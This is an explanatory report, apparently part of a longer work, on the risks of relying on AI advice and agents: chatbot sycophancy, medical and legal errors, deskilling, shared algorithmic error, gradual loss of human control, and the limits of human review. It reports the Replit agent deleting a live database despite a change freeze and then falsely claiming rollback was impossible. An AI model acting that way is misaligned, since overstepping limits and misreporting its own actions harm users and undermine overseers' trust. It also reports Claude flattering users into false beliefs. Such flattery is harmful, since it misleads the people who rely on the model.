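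Detectives usually have time to check a match before making an arrest. The Fargo frauds were at least a month old when police got their warrant, and nine months passed between the incident at McDonald's and Dillon's arrest. Taking a few more days would have done little harm in either case. Missile crews may have only seconds, and if they hesitate over a real missile, people on their own side may die. Most of the checking therefore has to happen in advance, when the Army tests the software, designs the displays and decides which mode to use.

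Teaching crews to distrust the system is also risky, as the US Navy found with AEGIS. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, under great stress during a fight with Iranian ships, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

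## What can go wrong when people follow AI advice or let an agent act?

People have good reason to check a chatbot's advice about their own lives, since they bear any loss. But if the advice is wrong, they may not find out, and nobody else is likely to either.

### Mistakes that nobody records

Suppose a woman loses her job and asks a chatbot how long she has to bring a claim for unfair dismissal. It tells her she has a year, but the limit where she lives is three months. She looks for work for four months, then calls a lawyer, who tells her she is too late. If the chatbot had wrongly told her that she had no case, she might never have called a lawyer or learned that the answer was wrong.

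People given false debts under Robodebt at least had a letter, a file and the right to go to a tribunal. No official made a decision about this woman, so she has nothing to appeal, and the only record is a conversation she may have deleted. Even a quick remedy won't help her if she never notices the error.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being. The figure was 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Some of these people may have weighed the advice carefully or already planned to do what it suggested, so the figures don't show how many deferred uncritically.

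### What Claude's users hand over

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million real consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A small AI model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks. The frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

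| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or provides invented information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to Claude, in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

The risks were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one risk, as were about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

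When a conversation risked distorting someone's beliefs, it was usually because Claude agreed too readily with what the user already thought, and rarely because it made something up. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Cheng and colleagues showing that several language models flatter people who ask for advice more than human advisers do. If a woman describes only her side of an argument and asks whether her partner is manipulative, the answer contains no independent evidence about him, even though it may feel like a second opinion.

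The researchers also found signs that people had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720), and that they had acted against their own values and regretted it in 0.018% (roughly 270). Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to say things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who adopted false beliefs went on believing them. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief got a thumbs up more often than average.

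The study can't show how these people's lives turned out. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation on its own, so they couldn't have known that a man left his wife on Claude's advice unless he said so in that conversation. Someone who regretted sending a message may have made up with the recipient the next day. The study also can't show what people would have done without Claude. Someone who thinks the police are following him may have believed it long before he opened the chat.

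The researchers think their counts of actual harm are probably too low, because many people never come back to report a regret. But classification errors could also make the counts too high. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,600 as severe for distorted beliefs, half the severe cases in the table's first row would be false. The researchers checked the model against human ratings, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human ones. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

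### Can people recognise bad medical advice?

Caution protects people only if they can tell good advice from bad. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025), using questions from a website where doctors answer the public. The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions, and four physicians graded its answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them.

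On a scale from 1 to 5, these readers rated the trustworthiness of the AI's inaccurate answers 4.06 on average, and that of the doctors' answers 3.85. They were about as willing to follow the inaccurate answers (3.85) as the doctors' (3.68). Neither difference was statistically significant.

The comparison with doctors is less alarming than it sounds. An answer counted as inaccurate even if three physicians graded it "maybe" and the fourth "yes", so not all of the answers counted as inaccurate were wrong. The doctors' answers averaged only 47 words, and PsyPost notes that doctors usually volunteer on such forums and may not have given their best answers. When other physicians graded the answers without knowing who wrote them, they rated the doctors' answers no more accurate than the AI's answers overall.

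It is more worrying that readers barely noticed the difference between the AI's accurate and inaccurate answers, which physicians could see. Readers rated the accurate answers 4.26 for trustworthiness, only 0.2 points higher than the inaccurate ones. They were only imagining that they were patients, and real patients might read more carefully. Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but that wouldn't make the remaining mistakes any easier for a layperson to spot.

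### A poisoning that could be reversed

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online and ate it for three months. The bromide in his blood reached more than 200 times the normal upper limit. In hospital he began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and the doctors held him there against his will.

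His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT had told him. He remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, which is true for some purposes, such as cleaning. When the doctors asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

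The man may therefore have misapplied a correct answer. Either way, he ate bromide for three months, apparently without looking up whether it was safe, although doctors have known for over a century that it can cause psychiatric symptoms. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, responded by pointing to its terms of use, which tell users not to rely on its output as a sole source, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. But the man apparently didn't check other sources even though he had studied nutrition at college.

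After three weeks of treatment, his blood chemistry was normal and his psychosis had improved, and two weeks after leaving hospital he was stable without medication. The harm was serious but, as far as anyone can tell, mostly reversible, because his body could still clear the bromide once he stopped eating it. He can't get back the weeks he spent in hospital and in fear. If he had badly injured himself while trying to escape, the same mistake could have caused permanent harm.

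The woman who missed the deadline for her claim was not physically hurt, but her loss was permanent. How serious a harm is and whether it can be reversed are therefore separate questions, and alarming cases like the man's illness do not always have the most lasting effects. They are easier to discover, though. His illness was so strange that his doctors asked what he had been eating. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a lump and a doctor finds a tumour a year later, the doctor has little reason to ask whether the patient consulted a chatbot.

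### What would people have done otherwise?

Many people who ask a chatbot for advice can't afford a doctor or lawyer, so the fair comparison is often with no advice at all. Suppose 1,000 people face a medical decision, and 300 would choose badly on their own. With a chatbot, 240 of those 300 choose well, but 40 people who would have chosen well are misled. The number of bad choices falls from 300 to 100. Case reports will include some of the 40 people who were misled, but not the 240 who were helped.

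Real chatbots may not help nearly that much. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them to work out what was wrong and what to do. They randomly assigned each person to use a language model or a different source of help, and concluded that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. Nature Asia (2026) reports that they also read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the model sometimes gave misleading answers. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now well out of date.

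*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with real patients, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital, apparently in 2025. The researchers randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointment and compared them with patients of the same doctors who were not offered it. The chatbot nearly always attached warnings when it mentioned antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this difference to developers' fear of liability, since a developer could be sued over a harmful drug recommendation but bears none of the cost of an unnecessary test.

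Patients who were offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription (from a baseline of 87%) and 2.7 points more likely to have a test (from 23%). Only 17% of them used it, so the estimated effects on actual users were larger, at 27 and 16 points. The researchers found no evidence of worse health in the short term. They couldn't tell whether patients were better off overall, because some may have gone without medicines they needed.

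These patients all had appointments with a doctor, who could reject the chatbot's suggestions. The effects were largely absent among doctors who emphasised their own authority. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who have no doctor, and a recommendation to get tested does little for someone who can't afford the test.

Even people who have a doctor may use a chatbot to decide whether to make an appointment. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study of patients, participants often relied on language models before a visit to work out which symptoms needed medical attention. False reassurance at that stage could keep a patient from consulting a doctor she could easily have seen.

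The evidence on money and law is similarly mixed. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which language models generally gave good long-term financial advice, though the quality depended heavily on how people phrased their questions. MIT Sloan adds that the models told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even when they had savings. In law, Chen and colleagues cite research by Shah and Levy (2026), who found that generative AI had substantially increased the number of people representing themselves in US federal civil courts. This helps people who would otherwise have given up a good claim, but it may hurt those who would otherwise have hired a lawyer.

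Studies of newer tools tend not to measure the outcomes that matter most. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which Google offered to 5,960 adults through its health app, found that people felt better prepared for an appointment after using a specially designed AI agent. But it compared the agent with an ordinary chatbot rather than with no help, and it didn't measure whether anyone's health improved. Chatbots may well help people who have nobody else to ask, and better models should help them more, but these studies don't show how large that benefit is.

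### When the system acts by itself

An AI *agent* carries out actions itself, such as sending emails, moving money or deleting files, so its mistakes can take effect within seconds. Bad advice does nothing until a person acts on it. The man with bromism had to order the bromide and eat it for weeks, and he could have changed his mind at any point. If an agent wrongly deletes a file that nobody has backed up, the loss is immediately permanent.

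In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain English instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, so he wasn't deferring to the agent when it deleted the data, but he had relied on written instructions to restrain an agent that was able to change the live database. Replit's chief executive said the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

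According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked.

Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim. There were good reasons to doubt it. By his account, the agent had already produced fake data and false reports that day. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's documentation, according to which a rollback also reverses changes to the database. Believing the agent without checking was therefore uncritical deference, even though the claim was about its own actions. A language model can generate a false account of what it has done as easily as a false medical answer, although people may assume that a system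 knows its own actions best.

People who wrongly believe a loss is permanent may stop trying to reverse it until it is too late. Lemkin's mistake did little harm because he soon tested the claim that the database could not be restored. If he had believed it for longer, he might have paid someone to rebuild the database, or lost the chance to restore it when the old versions expired.

Wrongly telling a user that an action can be undone is more dangerous than wrongly telling them it can't. Suppose an agent asks a shop owner for permission to delete her old customer records and wrongly assures her that a backup exists. She agrees because she thinks she can restore them later, but she would have refused if she had known the deletion was permanent. Replit markets its service to people who can't write code, and they may be the least able to check such a claim.

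## Which harms to a whole society could be hard to undo?

When one person follows bad advice from an AI system, others can often notice the mistake and help correct it. That becomes harder if nearly everybody relies on the same system, or if few people can still do the work without it. Most of the evidence for lasting damage to a whole society is indirect, and it is much stronger for some kinds of damage than for others.

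### Loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation can weaken the people meant to supervise it. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left an operator to watch the machine and take over if it failed.

An operator who controls a plant by hand learns to bring it to a new setting smoothly, with a few well-timed actions. After a long period of only watching, he loses that timing and may overshoot when he takes over. He also takes over only when something has gone wrong, when the job demands the most skill. Bainbridge thought knowledge fades in a similar way, because people remember best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.

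Watching the machine is also hard. Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. If the computer uses more information and decides faster than a person could, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

Her argument is most worrying when applied to the next generation. The operators of her day had learned to run their plants by hand and drew on that experience when they supervised the machines, but their successors would not have it. A society could therefore automate a task and see little decline in the quality of supervision until the last people who had learned to do the task by hand retired.

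*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether 19 doctors at four centres in Poland had lost skill. The doctors used a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days but not others.

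The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those the same doctors did *without* it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5), or about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study, so inexperience can't explain the fall, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

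Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they can't rule out that the doctors were rushing more.

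The results *with* AI are also hard to interpret. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That is 2.9 percentage points higher than their rate without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than their rate before it was introduced. Perhaps their skills had declined and the software made up only part of the loss. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could also have lowered the rates both with and without AI. If the decline in skill is real, trials may have exaggerated the benefits of these tools, because the doctors who worked without AI in those trials may have already lost some skill by using it on other days.

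Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, so it isn't clear that the doctors missed many growths that would soon have become cancer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence that medical AI erodes clinicians' skills in only this one study.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had the software, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The difference between the first and last figures was not statistically significant for either group.

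The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Their trial could also have missed a loss, because the less experienced doctors would normally have improved over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases. Neither study tests Bainbridge's main worry, since all these doctors had learned to work without the software before they used it.

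### Is this any worse than a calculator?

People who use calculators get worse at arithmetic, and hardly anyone minds. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of skill can also be acceptable when doctors use AI. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can focus on others, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong.

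That condition is harder to meet than the comparison suggests. Someone who has forgotten long multiplication can still tell, from a rough sense of size, that 20 items at £3 each can't cost £6,000. But to notice that software has missed a growth, a doctor has to find the growth herself, using the skill that the software replaced. The comparison works better where something else, such as a laboratory test, will reveal the error in time.

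Individual doctors can probably keep or recover the skill through practice. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is too risky. She noted that simulators can't prepare operators for faults nobody has foreseen, and that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training because their operators rarely step in. A profession that had stopped teaching the unaided skill would take much longer to recover than a doctor who was out of practice.

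### Shared error

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good candidate 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will reject her only once in ten billion cases (0.1¹⁰). If they all follow the same model, they will all reject her in 10% of cases. Each employer's error rate is the same either way, so none of them would notice the difference by checking its own decisions.

Even one or two independent employers greatly reduce the risk. If nine employers share the model and one decides for itself, the chance that all ten wrongly reject her falls from 10% to 1%. With two independent employers, it falls to 0.1%. Human recruiters are not fully independent of each other. Many may distrust a career gap, for example, so even without a shared model, the chance that all ten wrongly reject her is higher than one in ten billion.

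Shared errors are also harder to discover. When employers judge separately, one may hire a woman the others rejected, and her success shows that they were wrong. If they all reject her, she never gets the chance to show that she could do the job.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a hiring algorithm can also lower the overall quality of hires, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own recruiters. In their model, two firms choose in random order and hire one person each, taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm uses either its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

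For example, suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary. A recruiter ranks the excellent one first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. The algorithm does better, with 60%, 20% and 20%.

| Who uses the algorithm | Firm A hires her | Firm B hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 40.6% | 40.6% | 81.3% |
| Firm A only | 47.5% | 37.5% | 85.0% |
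| Both firms | 40.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |

When two firms can use the same hiring algorithm, each is more likely to hire a strong candidate if it does, whatever the other firm chooses. Both therefore adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. If the algorithm ranks the candidate third, both firms miss her, whereas a second recruiter would have assessed her independently.

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap if two conditions hold. One is that an independent opinion is useful: when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must still be better on average than the runner-up in the same ranking. The other is that a firm choosing second does better when the firm ahead of it ranks candidates less accurately, because that firm is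 more likely to leave a good candidate available.

The theorem does not mean that every shared algorithm does harm. In the example, the trap exists only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 56% and 62.5% of the time. Below that range, the firms would not both choose the algorithm, and above it, the two firms together hire better people with the algorithm than they would with their recruiters.

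The loss can also be small, and in the example above it is just over one percentage point. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a mathematical limit on how much overall quality a hiring market can lose this way, and concludes that markets that fit its model seem to face no grave risk to overall welfare. But overall welfare here means the quality of the people hired, so it can stay high even when every employer rejects the same few candidates.

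These results are mathematical, so they can't show how often real employers' systems reject the same people. If language models from different developers make the same mistakes, buying from several suppliers will protect candidates less than it appears to.

A shared error is in one respect easy to reverse, because correcting a single model corrects it for every employer, but people already rejected can't get back the years they might have spent building a career. The second row of the table suggests that having firms choose in different ways is a better safeguard, because the best candidate is most likely to get a job when the two firms do so.

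### Loss of alternatives

Switching off a faulty system is easy only if something can take its place. Suppose a benefits office needs 80 caseworkers to decide its claims by hand, and each caseworker, once trained, can train two more a year. If the office kept ten caseworkers when it automated, it would have 30 after one year and 90 after two. If it kept only one, it would need four years to reach 80. If it kept none, it would first have to find someone elsewhere who still knew how to do the work.

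An office can also lose its records, and the people who remember why an odd-looking rule exists, even if no single cut looks reckless. A manager who closes an archive that nobody has visited for three years saves money on something the office doesn't currently use.

Alternatives to an AI system can disappear before anyone has shown that the system works. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people and firms may stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it. If students avoid a profession for that reason, it will be short of trained people even if the AI turns out not to be good enough, and the shortage will then become a reason to use the AI.

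The cases described earlier offer limited support for this worry. Michigan gave up its automatic fraud decisions and Australia gave up relying on averaged income alone, so neither government had become too dependent on its software to stop using it. But both systems were less than five years old, and many people still remembered the earlier procedures. An office that had used such software for 20 years might find it much harder to stop, although this is inferred from how organisations work, not from the two cases.

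Keeping an alternative costs money every year, and it may look like waste until someone needs it. The cheapest version may be a simple backup for the most important functions. Bainbridge mentions a proposal for industrial plants in which operators would see the main readings on displays wired directly to the equipment and use the computer only for detail. A benefits office could have some staff decide a share of claims by hand, which would preserve both the skill and the procedure.

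Rehiring caseworkers would not restore people's trust. Kulveit and colleagues note that even basic functions of a democratic state, such as collecting taxes, depend on most people cooperating voluntarily. The parents whom the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated as fraudsters have good reason to avoid officials, even when they need help, and their children may learn the same caution. Counts of debts and care placements do not measure this harm, so its extent is uncertain. It could outlast the software by decades, because even after a refund, a family would probably need years of fair treatment before it felt safe asking the state for help again.

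### Loss of collective control

Kulveit and colleagues forecast that more capable AI could lead humanity to gradually and permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Nobody has observed this happening. The forecast depends on a chain of six claims, each open to dispute.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees it. Many people would deny this about their own government, and the researchers accept that such systems have at times driven people to genocide. Their argument depends only on these systems serving people better now than they would if they didn't need people at all.

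They say these systems keep serving people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and partly because the systems depend on human work. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so firms need people as workers and customers. States expanded education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Many countries do look after pensioners who will never work or fight again. This is weak evidence that a state that needed nobody's labour would look after its people, because pensioners can vote and live among working people who expect to grow old themselves.

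If AI did most of the work, both kinds of influence would weaken, because a strike doesn't threaten an employer who can manage without staff. Kulveit and colleagues think AI would differ from earlier automation. A calculator does the arithmetic but a person still decides what to calculate, whereas AI systems can increasingly do both.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes posted online, objects that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The likely result would then be a few extremely powerful people rather than a powerless humanity. This is a serious objection to the forecast as stated, but that outcome would still be bad for people who own nothing. Legal ownership also doesn't guarantee control. British officials collect taxes in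 the King's name, but he doesn't decide how much they collect or how the government spends it.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to pursue existing bad incentives more effectively. For instance, a media company that profits from outrage could use AI to test thousands of versions of a story and publish the most infuriating one. The critical notes reply that people with honest and capable AI advisers would learn of such dangers in time to act. They add that handing decisions to AI systems that serve human interests could be good, because people can be selfish and incompetent. Much depends on whose interests a system serves, since one that faithfully serves a company or a ministry may still work against the public.

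Problems in one area could then make problems in others worse. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers with AI could spend the money on lobbying for favourable laws and shaping public opinion. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise against changes that threaten them, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough voters believed that AI was about to take their jobs, they might elect a government that restricted AI before those jobs were lost. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that people's expectations of advanced AI cause before the technology arrives.

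His objection makes it less plausible that people would lose power without an upheaval, although an upheaval could also end badly. Kulveit and colleagues give resistance more attention than he suggests. They expect those who refuse to automate to lose out to competitors who automate. Whether this happens depends on how well governments can restrain that competition.

The final claim is that people would lose so much influence that they could no longer secure even their basic needs, and might die out. In the critical notes, the author argues that a slow process would give people time to understand it and respond, and that the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control themselves. The author's rough guess, formed over a couple of days, is that everyone losing power while AI systems do what their makers intend is about ten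 times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues' own figures show no sign that the process has begun. When they wrote, the share of US GDP paid to workers had stayed near 60% for over a century. A steep fall in that share would be an early warning, as would a government drawing most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies and little from its citizens' work.

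"Gradual Disempowerment" says that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping humans from gradually losing influence to AI. Waiting for clearer signs can weaken people's ability to respond. Workers, for example, can win concessions by striking while their employers still need them. If they wait until AI can do their jobs, they will have lost the power to bargain over how employers use it.

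## When should a decision wait for a check, and which checks work?

People can lose bargaining power by waiting, but waiting can help if they are about to do something irreversible and expect to learn more soon. Checking an AI system's output is one way to learn more. Whether a check justifies the delay depends largely on how many errors it catches, and some common checks catch very few.

### The value of keeping an option open

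Economists developed the general argument for waiting in the 1970s while studying whether to build on wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year argued that an irreversible act has a disadvantage that a reversible one lacks, because anyone who commits to it gives up the chance to use what they learn later. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear now or later.

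Suppose a benefits office has had software summarise its old paper files and now wants to shred them. Storing them would cost £10,000 this year and £40,000 in total after that. There is a 30% chance that the summaries are badly wrong, in which case losing the files would cost £100,000. If the office has to make a final decision now, it should shred the files, because shredding has an expected cost of £30,000 and keeping them would cost £50,000.

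Now suppose a test will show within a year whether the summaries are sound. The office can store the files until then, shred them if the summaries pass, and pay the further £40,000 only if they fail. The expected cost is £10,000 + 30% × £40,000, or £22,000, which is £8,000 less than shredding now. If the office could cheaply recreate the files, it would have no reason to wait.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the value of the information as a difference. If *A* and *B* are the later values of the two options, it is

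E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

where E means the expected value. The first term is what someone can expect if they choose after learning the facts, and the second is what they can expect if they choose before. The difference can't be negative, because a person who learns something useless can still make the choice they would have made anyway. For the office it is £18,000, of which £10,000 goes on another year's storage.

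Waiting has this value only if the decision maker learns something while waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever anyone decided about the land. Errors in AI outputs seldom come to light just because time passes. A caseworker who waits a month without opening the employer's letter knows no more than she did at the start. Delay can also do damage. The OECD gives the example of a climate that keeps warming while governments wait for better science.

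### A rule for a single decision

The earlier rule for when to check an output left out the harm a check can do by overturning a correct one. Including that harm, a check is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*

On the left, *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the share of errors the check catches, and *L* is the irreversible loss from acting on an error. On the right, *c* is the cost of the check, including any delay, *f* is the share of correct outputs that the check wrongly overturns, and *G* is the loss each time that happens. The earlier rule used *e* for *p* and *q* for *d*.

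Suppose a program recommends stopping people's benefits and is wrong in 2% of cases. Each wrongful stop does irreversible harm valued at £50,000. Each review costs £100. Reviews catch 60% of the errors, but they also overturn 1% of the correct recommendations, at a cost of £5,000 each. The table shows this case and what happens when one number changes.

| Situation | Loss the check prevents | Cost of the check | Check before acting? |
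|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | £600 | £149 | Yes |
| The reviewer catches only 10% of errors | £100 | £149 | No |
| Delay raises *c* to £1,000 | £600 | £1,049 | No |
| The harm is mostly reversible, so *L* is £5,000 | £60 | £149 | No |

If the other numbers stay as they are in the first row, the reviewer has to catch about 15% of the errors for the review to be worthwhile. An inattentive reviewer is therefore worse than none, because the review causes delay and mistaken reversals but provides little protection.

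The third row fits a hospital whose software reads a scan and recommends emergency treatment. The recommendation is right for 98 patients in 100, and all of them get worse while they wait for a second doctor. The hospital does less harm if it starts treatment while the second doctor reads the scan.

These sums are invented, and some losses have no price, but the rule can work without money if the check prevents the same kind of loss that the delay causes. If a second reading would prevent three deaths in every 10,000 patients and the delay would cause five, the hospital shouldn't wait for the reading.

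Some groups can have a much higher *p* than others. If the program is wrong 20% of the time for people with three part-time jobs, checking one of their cases prevents an expected loss of £6,000, so even an office that can't afford to check every case should check theirs.

### How well do human reviewers do?

Lawmakers who require a person to review automated decisions assume that *d* is high. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world and checked this assumption against the research. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

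His main objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having somebody approve each one without thinking. Discretion doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people who would be released based on their scores, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining how a system reached its answer can make people trust the system more even when the answer is wrong.

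Green also objects that these policies make bad systems look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him, the first US case of its kind known at the time. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective was disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies that supplied the system more responsible than the detective.

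Green would replace this kind of review with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable. If the agency planned to rely on human reviewers, it would also need experimental evidence that reviewers can catch the algorithm's errors, first from laypeople and then from staff like its own. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does for surveillance technology.

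Green would ban some uses outright, however accurate the system is. But where a decision needs little discretion and the system has proved trustworthy, he would let it do most or all of the work, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. In terms of the rule above, he wants agencies to measure *d* and *f* before they rely on a reviewer.

### Can review be made to work?

Some reviewers catch errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of its mistakes. In Medicare's AI reviews, physicians in Texas approved more than half of the requests not initially approved. Reviewers' performance therefore seems to depend on the setting, and Green says how much better design could improve it is an open question. These results are compatible with his proposal, since an agency with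 good reviewers could test them and show the results.

Public approval of each system could be slow. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes how US regulators took three years and dealt with 700,000 public comments to change one number in an air pollution standard. They used the notice-and-comment procedure that Green recommends for national agencies. US federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", so applying the procedure even to just the high-impact uses would take a lot of work.

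Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests and versions, and go through a new public process only when they substantially change the system. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard. One good audit could cover thousands of decisions, so auditing would take fewer resources than reviewing each decision thoroughly.

But an audit of the whole system can't find the letter in one claimant's file. It also shifts deference to the audit, because a court that accepts a weak audit makes much the same mistake as the ministers who relied on the Ombudsman's report about Robodebt. Green's plan has a similar weakness. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a submission that left out income averaging. Publishing the submission might have helped, since welfare charities and lawyers could have asked how the department planned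 to calculate the debts.

### Deciding before seeing the output

One way to improve a reviewer's judgment is to have her record it before she sees the system's answer. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step designed to make someone think before accepting an answer.

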